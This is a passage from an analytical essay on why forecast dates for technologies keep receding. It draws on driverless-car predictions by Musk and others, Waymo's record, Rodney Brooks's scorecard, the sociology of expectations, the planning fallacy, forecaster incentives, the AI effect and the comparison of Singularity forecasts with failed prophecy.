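| Sergey Brin, Google co-founder | 2012 | ordinary people can use driverless cars within five years | Google's project, now called Waymo, opened a public service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Nissan | 2013 | several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | not met |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | 2015 | his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | not met |
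| Ford | 2016 | cars without steering wheels or pedals in a taxi service in 2021 | Argo AI, the company Ford backed to do this, shut down in 2022 |
| Lyft | 2016 | self-driving cars provide most of its rides within five years | Lyft gave up developing them in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | none in 2020 |

Urmson said that his team was committed to sparing his son the driving test, so his date was closer to a goal than a forecast. Some companies pushed back their dates before they had missed them. In 2015 Ford's chief executive gave a date of 2020, and a year later he gave 2021. In 2014 Audi gave a date of 2017, and in 2017 it gave 2020. If each pair of forecasts was for the same milestone, both companies' dates moved back one year for each year that passed, a drift rate of 1.

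The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says that 18 were due by the end of 2025 and that none has come true. That verdict depends on reading the predictions strictly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also mark most of the forecasts on their own list as too optimistic, but they admit that some might count as correct if a pilot taxi service were enough.

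### Musk's yearly date

Musk has forecast full autonomy so often that his drift rate is easy to calculate. Several of his statements refer to "level 5", a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. A level 4 car also needs no driver, but only within a set area and in suitable weather.

| Statement made | What he expected | By | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | complete autonomy | December 2017 | 24 months |
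| May 2017 | drivers can sleep at the wheel | May 2019 | 24 months |
| February 2019 | full self-driving with no interventions | end of 2019 | 10 months |
| July 2020 | basic functionality for level 5 | end of 2020 | 5 months |
| January 2021 | more reliable than a human driver | end of 2021 | 11 months |
| April 2022 | as capable as a human driver | end of 2022 | 8 months |
| May 2023 | full autonomy | end of 2023 | 7 months |
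| October 2024 | unsupervised driving in Texas and California | end of 2025 | 14 months |
| January 2026 | fully autonomous cars in a quarter to half of the United States | end of 2026 | 11 months |

Between the first and last statements, the predicted date moved nine years in about ten, a drift rate of 0.9. The time between each statement and its predicted date fell from two years to one and then stopped falling. From January 2021 to January 2026, the predicted date moved five years, a drift rate of 1, even though the 2026 claim covered only part of one country.

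Musk's forecasts failed too often for bad luck to explain. In each year from 2019 to 2023, and again in 2025, he expected success by the end of that year. If he had given each forecast only a 50% chance, all six would fail one time in 64. At 90%, which is closer to how confident he sounded, all six would fail one time in a million. He said in 2023 that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. In 2024 a judge dismissed an investors' lawsuit over such statements, accepting Tesla's argument that they were "puffery", or vague corporate optimism.

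### Why the last errors take longest

A car that makes one serious error every 1,000 miles completes 99% of ten-mile trips without one, so a demonstration ride will nearly always go well. To reach one error per million miles, its developers must cut the error rate a thousandfold, which takes ten halvings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Getting from one error per mile to one per 1,000 miles also took ten, so by this count the car is only halfway to one error per million miles.

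Later halvings of the error rate also require more driving. To see ten errors, developers must drive 10,000 miles if the car makes one error per 1,000 miles, and ten million miles if it makes one per million. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders contrast this with the board-game program AlphaZero, which played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A car company has to collect much of its experience on real roads, which takes years and costs billions of dollars.

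Musk described the problem himself in 2017, when he said that nobody would sleep in a car that crashed one time in a thousand. Even so, he expected people to be sleeping in their cars by 2019.

Waymo reported that its safety drivers in California took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 30,000 miles in 2020. The takeover rate halved about 4.6 times in those five years, and at that pace ten halvings would take almost 11 years. This is only a rough guide to the pace of improvement, because many takeovers didn't prevent a serious error and each company decided which ones to report.

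There is better evidence in what still goes wrong. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a series of unusual situations that Waymo's cars have handled badly since December 2025:

- They passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out.
- They drove into flooded streets in Georgia and Texas.
- They entered closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California.
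- They disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

Waymo found it especially hard to fix how its cars handled construction zones. It stopped using freeways in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 cars to correct their software, and returned to freeways at the end of July. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped using freeways in other states too.

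A company can avoid some of the halvings by restricting where its cars go and having people help them. If a car recognises 99 of every 100 situations it can't handle and stops for advice, its serious errors fall a hundredfold, which is equal to between six and seven halvings. But this fails if too many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights. They sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what to do, and cars blocked junctions because the staff couldn't keep up.

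Driverless cars were also delayed because companies ran out of money or lost the public's trust, sometimes after a rare event. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the early leader in San Francisco until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. Cruise wasn't entirely open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service in 2023 and closed it in 2024.

### Brooks's predictions

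Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018 because he thought the public was drawing false conclusions from an "immense amount of hype" (Brooks 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). He promised to grade them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen *no earlier than* a given year.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
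|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, between fixed stops and with limits on weather and hours | 2021 | right |
| Such taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | right: Waymo reached ten in 2026 |
| Freeway lane where driverless cars travel fast and close together | 2024 | right, but nobody has built one |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | probably right: Waymo is in about 15 |
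| Driverless taxis in a major US city that go from any address to any other, even within a limited area | 2032 | too late by about eight years |
| A major city clears an area of parking and human drivers | 2027, and by 2031 | open |

Brooks's record is good, partly because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event comes too soon. He gets credit for the freeway lane even if nobody ever builds it. Only the last prediction in the table can also fail by giving too early a date. He was too optimistic about electric cars, which he expected to reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. They were below 9% in the first nine months of 2025.

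His clearest error was predicting too late a date. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032 or later. He doesn't fully count it, because people help the cars remotely and some drop-off points are less convenient than a human driver's. He is right that this differs from what companies promised in 2018. He also says that remote helpers are believed to step in every few miles, but Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports state data showing 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles.

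Brooks has made other errors in the same direction. Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported his warning in January 2024, after the trouble at Cruise, that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". In January 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of growing from five cities to ten that year, but it reached about 15. He also wrote that Tesla was years away from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel, but Tesla began carrying paying passengers in one, the Cybercab, in Austin that September. Federal regulators opened an investigation a day after the launch, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

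### Where driverless taxis run at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American metropolitan areas by most counts, though *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13. Its paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Uber is still far larger, with 13.5 billion trips in 2025 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*), or about 260 million a week.

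Growth has also slowed. In 2025 eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extended the trend of the previous two years to project that Waymo would give a million rides a week by early 2026, twice what it achieved. In California, its biggest market, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, only 8% more than in April. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger between July and September.

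The safety record is much stronger than the list of failures suggests. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than with human drivers. In its own later analysis, which covers 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. Those figures imply one injury crash every 260,000 miles for human drivers and one every 1.5 million miles for Waymo.

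These comparisons have limits. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, so the results are weak evidence about freeways, where its recent trouble has been. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are very rare. Americans suffer roughly one road death per 80 million miles, so even 270 million miles of driving would normally include only three or four deaths. But official data are consistent with Waymo's. Its cars had 6.0 collisions of any kind per million miles in California last quarter, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that its crash rate per mile has fallen every year since 2023.

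Tesla runs taxis without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and with a supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area. That is far short of the coverage Musk forecast for the end of this year. By October its unsupervised taxis had driven 3.3 million miles, too few to show much about how often they have serious crashes. Amazon's Zoox operates in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, and the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run paid services outside the United States.

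Most places have no driverless taxis. In January Brooks noted that Waymo had promised no date for cities with heavy snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver (Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026)), but it hasn't yet carried passengers through a winter there. In August it was only preparing to map streets in Germany and test cars there with drivers at the wheel (AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026)).

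### Wrong dates and wrong ideas

Brin was wrong mainly about the date. Ordinary people could ride in a driverless car three years later than he expected, though at first only in a few suburbs. Urmson's hope has come true in a small way, since teenagers in eight cities can now take a Waymo without an adult. Waymo first allowed this in Phoenix in 2025, about six years after his son reached driving age. Zoox and Tesla have built taxis without steering wheels, as Ford had planned to do.

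Nissan and Musk wrongly expected private cars that would drive themselves. A later date wouldn't make that forecast correct, because no company sells a car whose owner can safely sleep through any journey. Waymo instead owns a fleet, chooses the streets, pays people to help, and can take every car off the freeway at once. Because all this is expensive, Waymo has a reason to start in dense cities, where each car can serve many passengers.

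Brooks was right that driverless cars would spread slowly, but wrong about how the first driverless taxis would operate. He expected them to run between marked stops, like buses, and thought door-to-door service would take at least another 11 years. In San Francisco, Waymo went straight to picking people up near their homes.

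## How promises, incentives and selection move dates

In 2015 and 2016, several companies promised driverless cars for 2020 or 2021. They may have made similar estimates of the remaining work, but a company could also have chosen its date to match a rival's announcement or please investors. People who expected a much longer wait may have gone to work on something else. Such incentives and selection can move a predicted date even when the technology has not changed. Their effects are harder to detect than the drift that comes from time passing, which can occur without bias.

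### Promises that become requirements

The sociology of expectations studies how people make, spread and use promises about future technology, and how those promises affect research and funding. *Promising technology*, a doctoral thesis by Van Lente (1993), is one of the field's founding works. Its central claim is that promises turn into requirements, and it examines three cases: a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology for filtering liquids and gases, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

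*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) describes a cycle in which promises lead to funded projects and then to new promises. Someone first offers a vague picture of what a technology could do. Others work out which functions it would need, and that list becomes a funded project with some protection from critics. The researchers then have to deliver what was promised. Their results support a new promise, and the cycle starts again. The gap between promise and technology may shrink each time, though it doesn't always.

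Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, points out that a result can fall far short of what researchers promised as long as it persuades funders to pay for another round. Suppose a laboratory gets five-year grants and promises a working device by the end of each one. If each grant produces just enough progress to win the next, the promised date moves five years every five years, a drift rate of 1, and no funder feels cheated. Audétat finds that some technologies keep their funding and credibility as if they could postpone delivery forever. Others lose support despite producing real results, because they don't attract investors or an established industry objects.

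*Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) summarises a different ending that Van Lente also described. As problems become apparent, advocates have to defend their promises even more firmly, since any public doubt could drive supporters away. Eventually the effort is too great and the expectations collapse. In such a field, the predicted date would stay the same for years and then disappear, rather than slip gradually.

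Old grant applications could show whether this cycle moves dates, because they record the same team's promised dates at regular intervals. The dates should jump when a grant runs out if funding drives the drift, or after failed experiments if technical trouble does.

### What people remembered about pig organs

The most useful study for this question is Brown and Michael's *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003). It examines the already failed promise of xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. Brown and Michael used documents going back two decades or more, interviewed people in research, surgery and policy, and held discussion groups with members of the public.

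In the early 1990s, new genetic engineering methods let researchers give pig tissue some of the markers that the human immune system recognises as its own. One British company expected to start clinical trials in 1996. A regulator remembered thinking that they "just had to get over hyperacute rejection", the immune system's first violent attack on a foreign organ. But once researchers could prevent that, they found other immune barriers. The people Brown and Michael later interviewed thought the early optimism had been naive.

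Researchers disagreed about what to learn from the failure of xenotransplantation. A kidney surgeon who had worked on it didn't expect stem cells, the next promising field, to meet obstacles of the same size. He said that putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do", so he could learn little about human cells from its failure. A researcher from the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles. He blamed the pressure to raise money, which is the same in every new field.

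Brown and Michael explain the difference with the "certainty trough", an idea the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed in his work on nuclear missile guidance. People who produce knowledge are uncertain about it because they see what can go wrong. People who only use it are more confident. Those furthest away, such as supporters of a rival technology, are also uncertain. The surgeon had learned about pig organs first-hand but was only a prospective user of stem cells, so he still trusted their promise.

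This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Brown and Michael call it a small snapshot, and everyone was looking back after the disappointment, when it is easy to remember other people as foolish. The scientists closest to the work also often make the most confident claims in public, which doesn't fit the theory. Brown and Michael reply that scientists have two roles and speak as entrepreneurs when they are looking for investment. That may be true, but it lets the theory explain almost any confident researcher. A better test would be to ask people at different distances from a technology for an 80% range of dates, privately and before anyone knew the outcome. If the trough is real, managers and customers should give narrower ranges than researchers.

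The evidence doesn't settle whether the certainty trough applies to AI. People working on AGI have tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers, but the certainty trough is about how sure people are, and someone can be very sure of a late date.

Brown reports that the drug company Novartis withdrew funding almost overnight from the British company developing pig organs for transplant, just as leaks revealed that negative findings had been concealed. The Roslin researcher wondered whether there would ever be a "phase two". In 2025 American surgeons began the first formal trial of pig kidneys in living patients, 29 years after the date the British company had given.

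Brown also describes a 2003 British government report that suggested regulators would license gene therapies within five to ten years. Critics thought this much too optimistic, but Europe licensed its first gene therapy, Glybera, in 2012, within the predicted period. The critics were partly right, since hardly anyone used Glybera and its maker withdrew it in 2017.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

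By the time Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced a journal issue on expectations about technology, sociologists were describing these expectations as "performative", meaning that a forecast changes what people do. Unlike an eclipse forecast, a technology forecast can therefore affect the date of the event it predicts.

Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would need and when. Companies that made the machines for printing circuits had a reason to be ready on the roadmap's date, because their customers would be, and chipmakers had a reason to be early, because their rivals were reading the same roadmap.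 A column in Technology Review observed around 2004 that the prediction and the pace the industry set for itself had merged.

The chip industry treated its target dates as fixed and kept raising the budget to meet them, which helps to explain how Moore's law held while the research behind it grew 18-fold. In fusion, governments fixed the budget, and the predicted date moved.

The roadmaps can't be the whole explanation, since transistor counts had been doubling for twenty years before the first one, and no schedule could keep processor speeds rising after the mid-2000s. To measure how much the forecast contributed, researchers would have to check whether suppliers changed their spending after each roadmap came out, or compare chips with a similar industry that had no shared schedule. Internal investment plans would be better evidence than the trend, which would look the same whether people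 followed the forecast or the forecast was simply accurate.

A false promise can also bring the event forward. Suppose a technology needs 60 units of work and its funders pay for 2 a year, so it is 30 years away. An advocate claims it is only 10 years away, and the excited funders double the budget. The technology will now take 15 years. Five years later, the remaining 40 units will take another 10 years, and critics can fairly complain that the technology is still 10 years away. The promised date has receded by one year per year, yet the technology will arrive 15 years sooner than it would have without the promise.

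Forecasts can also prevent events. Von Foerster wanted his population curve to frighten people into having fewer children, and *AI 2027* is meant to persuade governments to slow AI down. If it succeeds, its date will move later and it will look like a bad forecast. Distinguishing a successful warning from a bad forecast requires knowing what the forecaster expected with and without the intervention, so it helps that *AI 2027* now states that its dates assume nobody slows AI down deliberately.

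### Tests of the hype cycle

Many people think expectations follow a "hype cycle", which the consulting firm Gartner has charted since 1995. Excitement about a new technology rises to a peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbs gradually to a plateau as people find out what the technology is good for. If every technology did this, the disappointment with AI agents in late 2025 would have been a sign that useful agents were coming.

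Most technologies don't follow Gartner's hype cycle from excitement through disappointment to widespread use. Michael Mullany, a technology investor, reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found that more than 50 technologies appeared for only one year, and just a handful moved through the phases even roughly as expected. In 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment phase never recover.

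*Comparing technological hype cycles*, by Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, found clear differences in how expectations rose and fell for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016) followed, from the late 1970s, the conversion of plant matter into gas for energy. The technology went through two cycles of hype and disappointment, plus a period of slower and more contested development. Expectations changed mostly in response to circumstances outside the field, and less in response to progress in the technology.

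That last finding is the most relevant to predicted dates. Any energy technology looks more attractive when oil is expensive, so its supporters may predict an earlier date even in a year when the engineering hasn't improved. A researcher could check for this by comparing the predicted dates in many forecasts with measures of technical progress and of outside conditions, such as energy prices or the amount of venture capital, to see which the dates follow.

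The hype cycle is hard to test partly because its vertical axis has no unit. Audétat notes that Gartner also takes part in the market for promises it describes, since a company may invest or pull out because of a technology's position on the chart. But the charts state how many years Gartner expects each technology to need before mainstream use, so anyone with a set of old charts could calculate the drift rate for every technology that appears more than once, including those that later disappeared from the charts.

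### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge dates when they have nothing to sell. They underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks have overrun, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In one study, they asked psychology students who were finishing their theses when they expected to hand them in, and when they would do so if everything went as well as possible or as badly as possible.

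| | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| Forecast if all went well | 27 |
| Best guess | 34 |
| Forecast if all went badly | 49 |
| Actual time | 55 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by their own best-guess date, and their average completion time was longer than their average worst-case forecast. In another study, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while forecasting. The students mostly described how the work would go and said little about how earlier work had gone. When the experimenters made them connect their past experience to the new forecast, the bias disappeared.

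A bias of this size would make a date slip, but it couldn't make one recede. Say that a task will really finish at time T, and that at each moment t the forecaster predicts only a fraction f of the time that remains:

predicted date = t + f(T − t), so drift rate = 1 − f.

For the students, f was 34/55, or about 0.6, which gives a drift rate of 0.4. The forecaster's date keeps moving later, but less and less time remains, and the prediction becomes correct on the day the work is done. Musk's drift rate of 0.9 would require f to be 0.1, so that everything took ten times as long as he said. No constant fraction is small enough to give a rate of 1 or more. A forecaster with such a rate has to be ignoring the work already done, or discovering new work as fast as the old work gets finished, as happened with the immune barriers.

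The planning fallacy may also not apply to AGI at all. The students were predicting how long their own work would take. When Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict how long a student would take, the observers *overestimated* the time. ITER's managers and the head of Tesla, like the students, are predicting their own work, but a superforecaster giving a date for AGI is an observer, and so is an academic who doesn't work on it.

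The recent record fits the planning fallacy quite well, since outside forecasters mostly underestimated AI progress while company heads were slightly too optimistic. But AI sped up after 2024, which would have led outsiders to underestimate progress anyway, and company heads have a financial incentive to be optimistic. To separate these explanations, one could ask engineers at several AI companies to predict privately, with a reward for accuracy, when their own project and a rival's will be finished. If the planning fallacy is at work, their predictions should be too early for their own project but not for the rival's.

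### What forecasters gain, and who becomes one

Companies raising money usually gain from promising a breakthrough soon. Brown and Michael describe how an entrepreneur can profit as soon as the share price rises, without ever fulfilling the promise, while investors, patients and governments suffer later if it fails. By then the entrepreneur may have moved to a newer field. In Iceland, the government encouraged people to support the genetics company deCODE, and many bought its shares and contributed to its research. Brown reports that by late 2002 the shares had fallen to less than a tenth of their original listed value.

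Campaigners who want governments to act on AI gain attention by predicting near dates too, though they lose some credibility with each missed date. Academics may have the opposite incentive, because a professor who predicts AGI in 2060 will probably have retired before anyone can check, while one who predicts 2030 risks looking foolish to colleagues. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has a reason to tell legislators that dangerous systems are a long way off.

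A predicted date recedes when there is an incentive to keep it a fixed number of years away. An investor who wants a return within ten years won't pay for a technology that is thirty years away, and a company won't want to promise one within months. If seven years is always the best answer to give, the date will move a year later every year. An incentive to name an early or late date doesn't by itself have this effect. If a company always names a date five years before the one it privately expects, both dates drift at the same rate. Comparing what the same person tells different audiences, such as investors, regulators and someone offering a bet, would provide evidence of such an incentive. Internal schedules, which sometimes come out in court cases, would be better evidence.

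Selection can skew forecasts even when the forecasters are honest. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it, so the people who know most about the subject will mostly be people who always expected it soon. Their early dates may still be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Asking students for their dates before they choose a field, and again years later, would help show how much of that agreement comes from selection. If those who went into AGI already gave earlier dates than other students, selection is part of the cause. If their dates moved only after they joined, they either learned something or copied their colleagues.

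If selection into a field stays constant, it can bias the average predicted date but doesn't make it shift over time. A change in who belongs to the field can shift it a long way. Suppose a field has 80 people who expect AGI in 2070 and 20 who expect it in 2035, an average of 2063. During a boom, enough optimists join to make the numbers equal, and the average falls to about 2052, more than ten years earlier, although nobody has changed their mind. If the newcomers leave during the next slump, the date will recede again. Researchers can't rule out this effect with surveys that question different people each time, so even a small panel that keeps the same members for many years would be very useful.

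Reporters and readers also select which forecasts get attention. This could make the predicted date for AGI appear to recede even if nobody ever revised a forecast. If people's dates were spread evenly across the century, and newspapers each year quoted only those 5 to 25 years away because nearer dates sound absurd and later ones dull, the average quoted date would recede by one year per year, from 2025 in 2010 to 2045 in 2030. This may be a large part of why AI has a reputation for always being twenty years away. It could be tested by comparing the forecasts newspapers quoted in each decade with surveys of the whole field at the time.

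Selection could explain the anecdotes behind the Maes-Garreau law, if people remember the ageing futurists who expect technology to save them from death and forget the others.

### The AI effect

AI researchers have their own explanation of why their goal keeps receding, known as the AI effect. The historian Pamela McCorduck described how, whenever a program did something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics decided that it hadn't needed intelligence after all. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized this as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," according to Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

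If the standard rises as fast as the machines improve, the predicted date recedes by a year every year, however quick the progress is. The complaint is sometimes fair, but changing the standard can also be an honest correction. In the same book, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess. People stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence because they had learned that a machine could play it without being generally intelligent.

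The AI effect can't be the main influence on forecasts whose wording stays the same. AI Impacts has kept the same wording since 2016 for its question about when machines will be able to do every task, and the answer has moved 19 years nearer. Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI" did recede, but the cause was a definition that couldn't be changed even after one of its tests went out of use.

Standards for AGI can also fall. A company launching a product may have an incentive to call it AGI, and 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already existed. To detect shifts in either direction, someone would have to ask people now which achievements would convince them, record the answers, and ask again after a machine had achieved everything listed. People who added new conditions would then have to explain what they had learned from the machine's success that made the old ones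 inadequate.

### The comparison with failed prophecy

Some critics think that belief in the Singularity is religious and that its dates resemble prophecies of the end of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compares books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel alienated from the present world and look forward to a radically better one, which they will enter in new and purified bodies. For Kurzweil and Moravec, the new body is a machine or a simulation. Geraci also argues that such books help win prestige and money for research in robotics and AI, a view close to that of the sociologists of expectations.

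The likeness is real for some writers. It fits Kurzweil, who hopes to live indefinitely, much better than it fits Good's argument about machines designing machines, or Kokotajlo, who expects the new world and is afraid of it. (Apocalypses are frightening too, of course, but their authors expected the right side to win.)

People who make this comparison often add that believers become more committed when the date passes. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. Flying saucers were to rescue her followers. Observers working for the three psychologists joined the group and pretended to believe. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the most committed members believed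 more strongly and began trying to convert people, though they had previously avoided publicity. Festinger used the story to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which says that people find conflict between their beliefs and the facts uncomfortable and try to reduce it, for example by finding others who agree with them.

On this view a missed date would make believers in the Singularity louder and more certain, but the story behind it seems to be false. Thomas Kelly went through newly opened archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) and found that the group had been trying to win converts well before the date. After the date passed, Martin recanted, the recruiting stopped and the group soon broke up. Kelly also found that the observers had interfered badly. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated"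 the climax of the events he was studying. Kelly concludes that the authors knew their central claims were untrue.

His findings remove the best-known evidence that failure makes believers more committed, and with it the main reason to expect this from people who predict the Singularity. Belief can still survive a failed prophecy. Martin continued to report messages from other worlds for decades, and other religious groups have outlived a failed date by choosing a new one or deciding that the event happened invisibly. The findings also don't refute the whole theory of cognitive dissonance, which other experiments support.

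How forecasters respond to a missed date is a better guide to whether they are behaving like prophets than what their books resemble. Prophets should explain failures away, keep the belief whatever happens, and change only the date. Kurzweil has done something like this, by counting late predictions as essentially correct and keeping 2029. *AI 2027* doesn't fit the pattern, because its team graded their own scenario and have moved their dates in both directions. A fuller test would take everyone who gave a date that has passed and record whether they admitted the miss and how far their next date moved. It would have to include sceptics whose "not before" dates proved too late, because they can explain away their misses as well.

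A forecaster with an obviously religious motive may still be right. People who hope to be saved from death have a motive to believe in a new medicine, but some new medicines do work. Rejecting a claim because of why someone believes it is the genetic fallacy.

A forecaster's motive affects how much his prediction should count as evidence. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the head of an AI company would publicly predict AGI within five years if it were coming by then, and an 80% chance that he would do so if it weren't, because investors like to hear it. His prediction then multiplies the odds of AGI within five years by only 9/8, which should raise a 50% estimate to about 53%. The motive makes his prediction nearly useless as evidence, but it is no reason to go below 50% or to discount any data or arguments he publishes that others can check.
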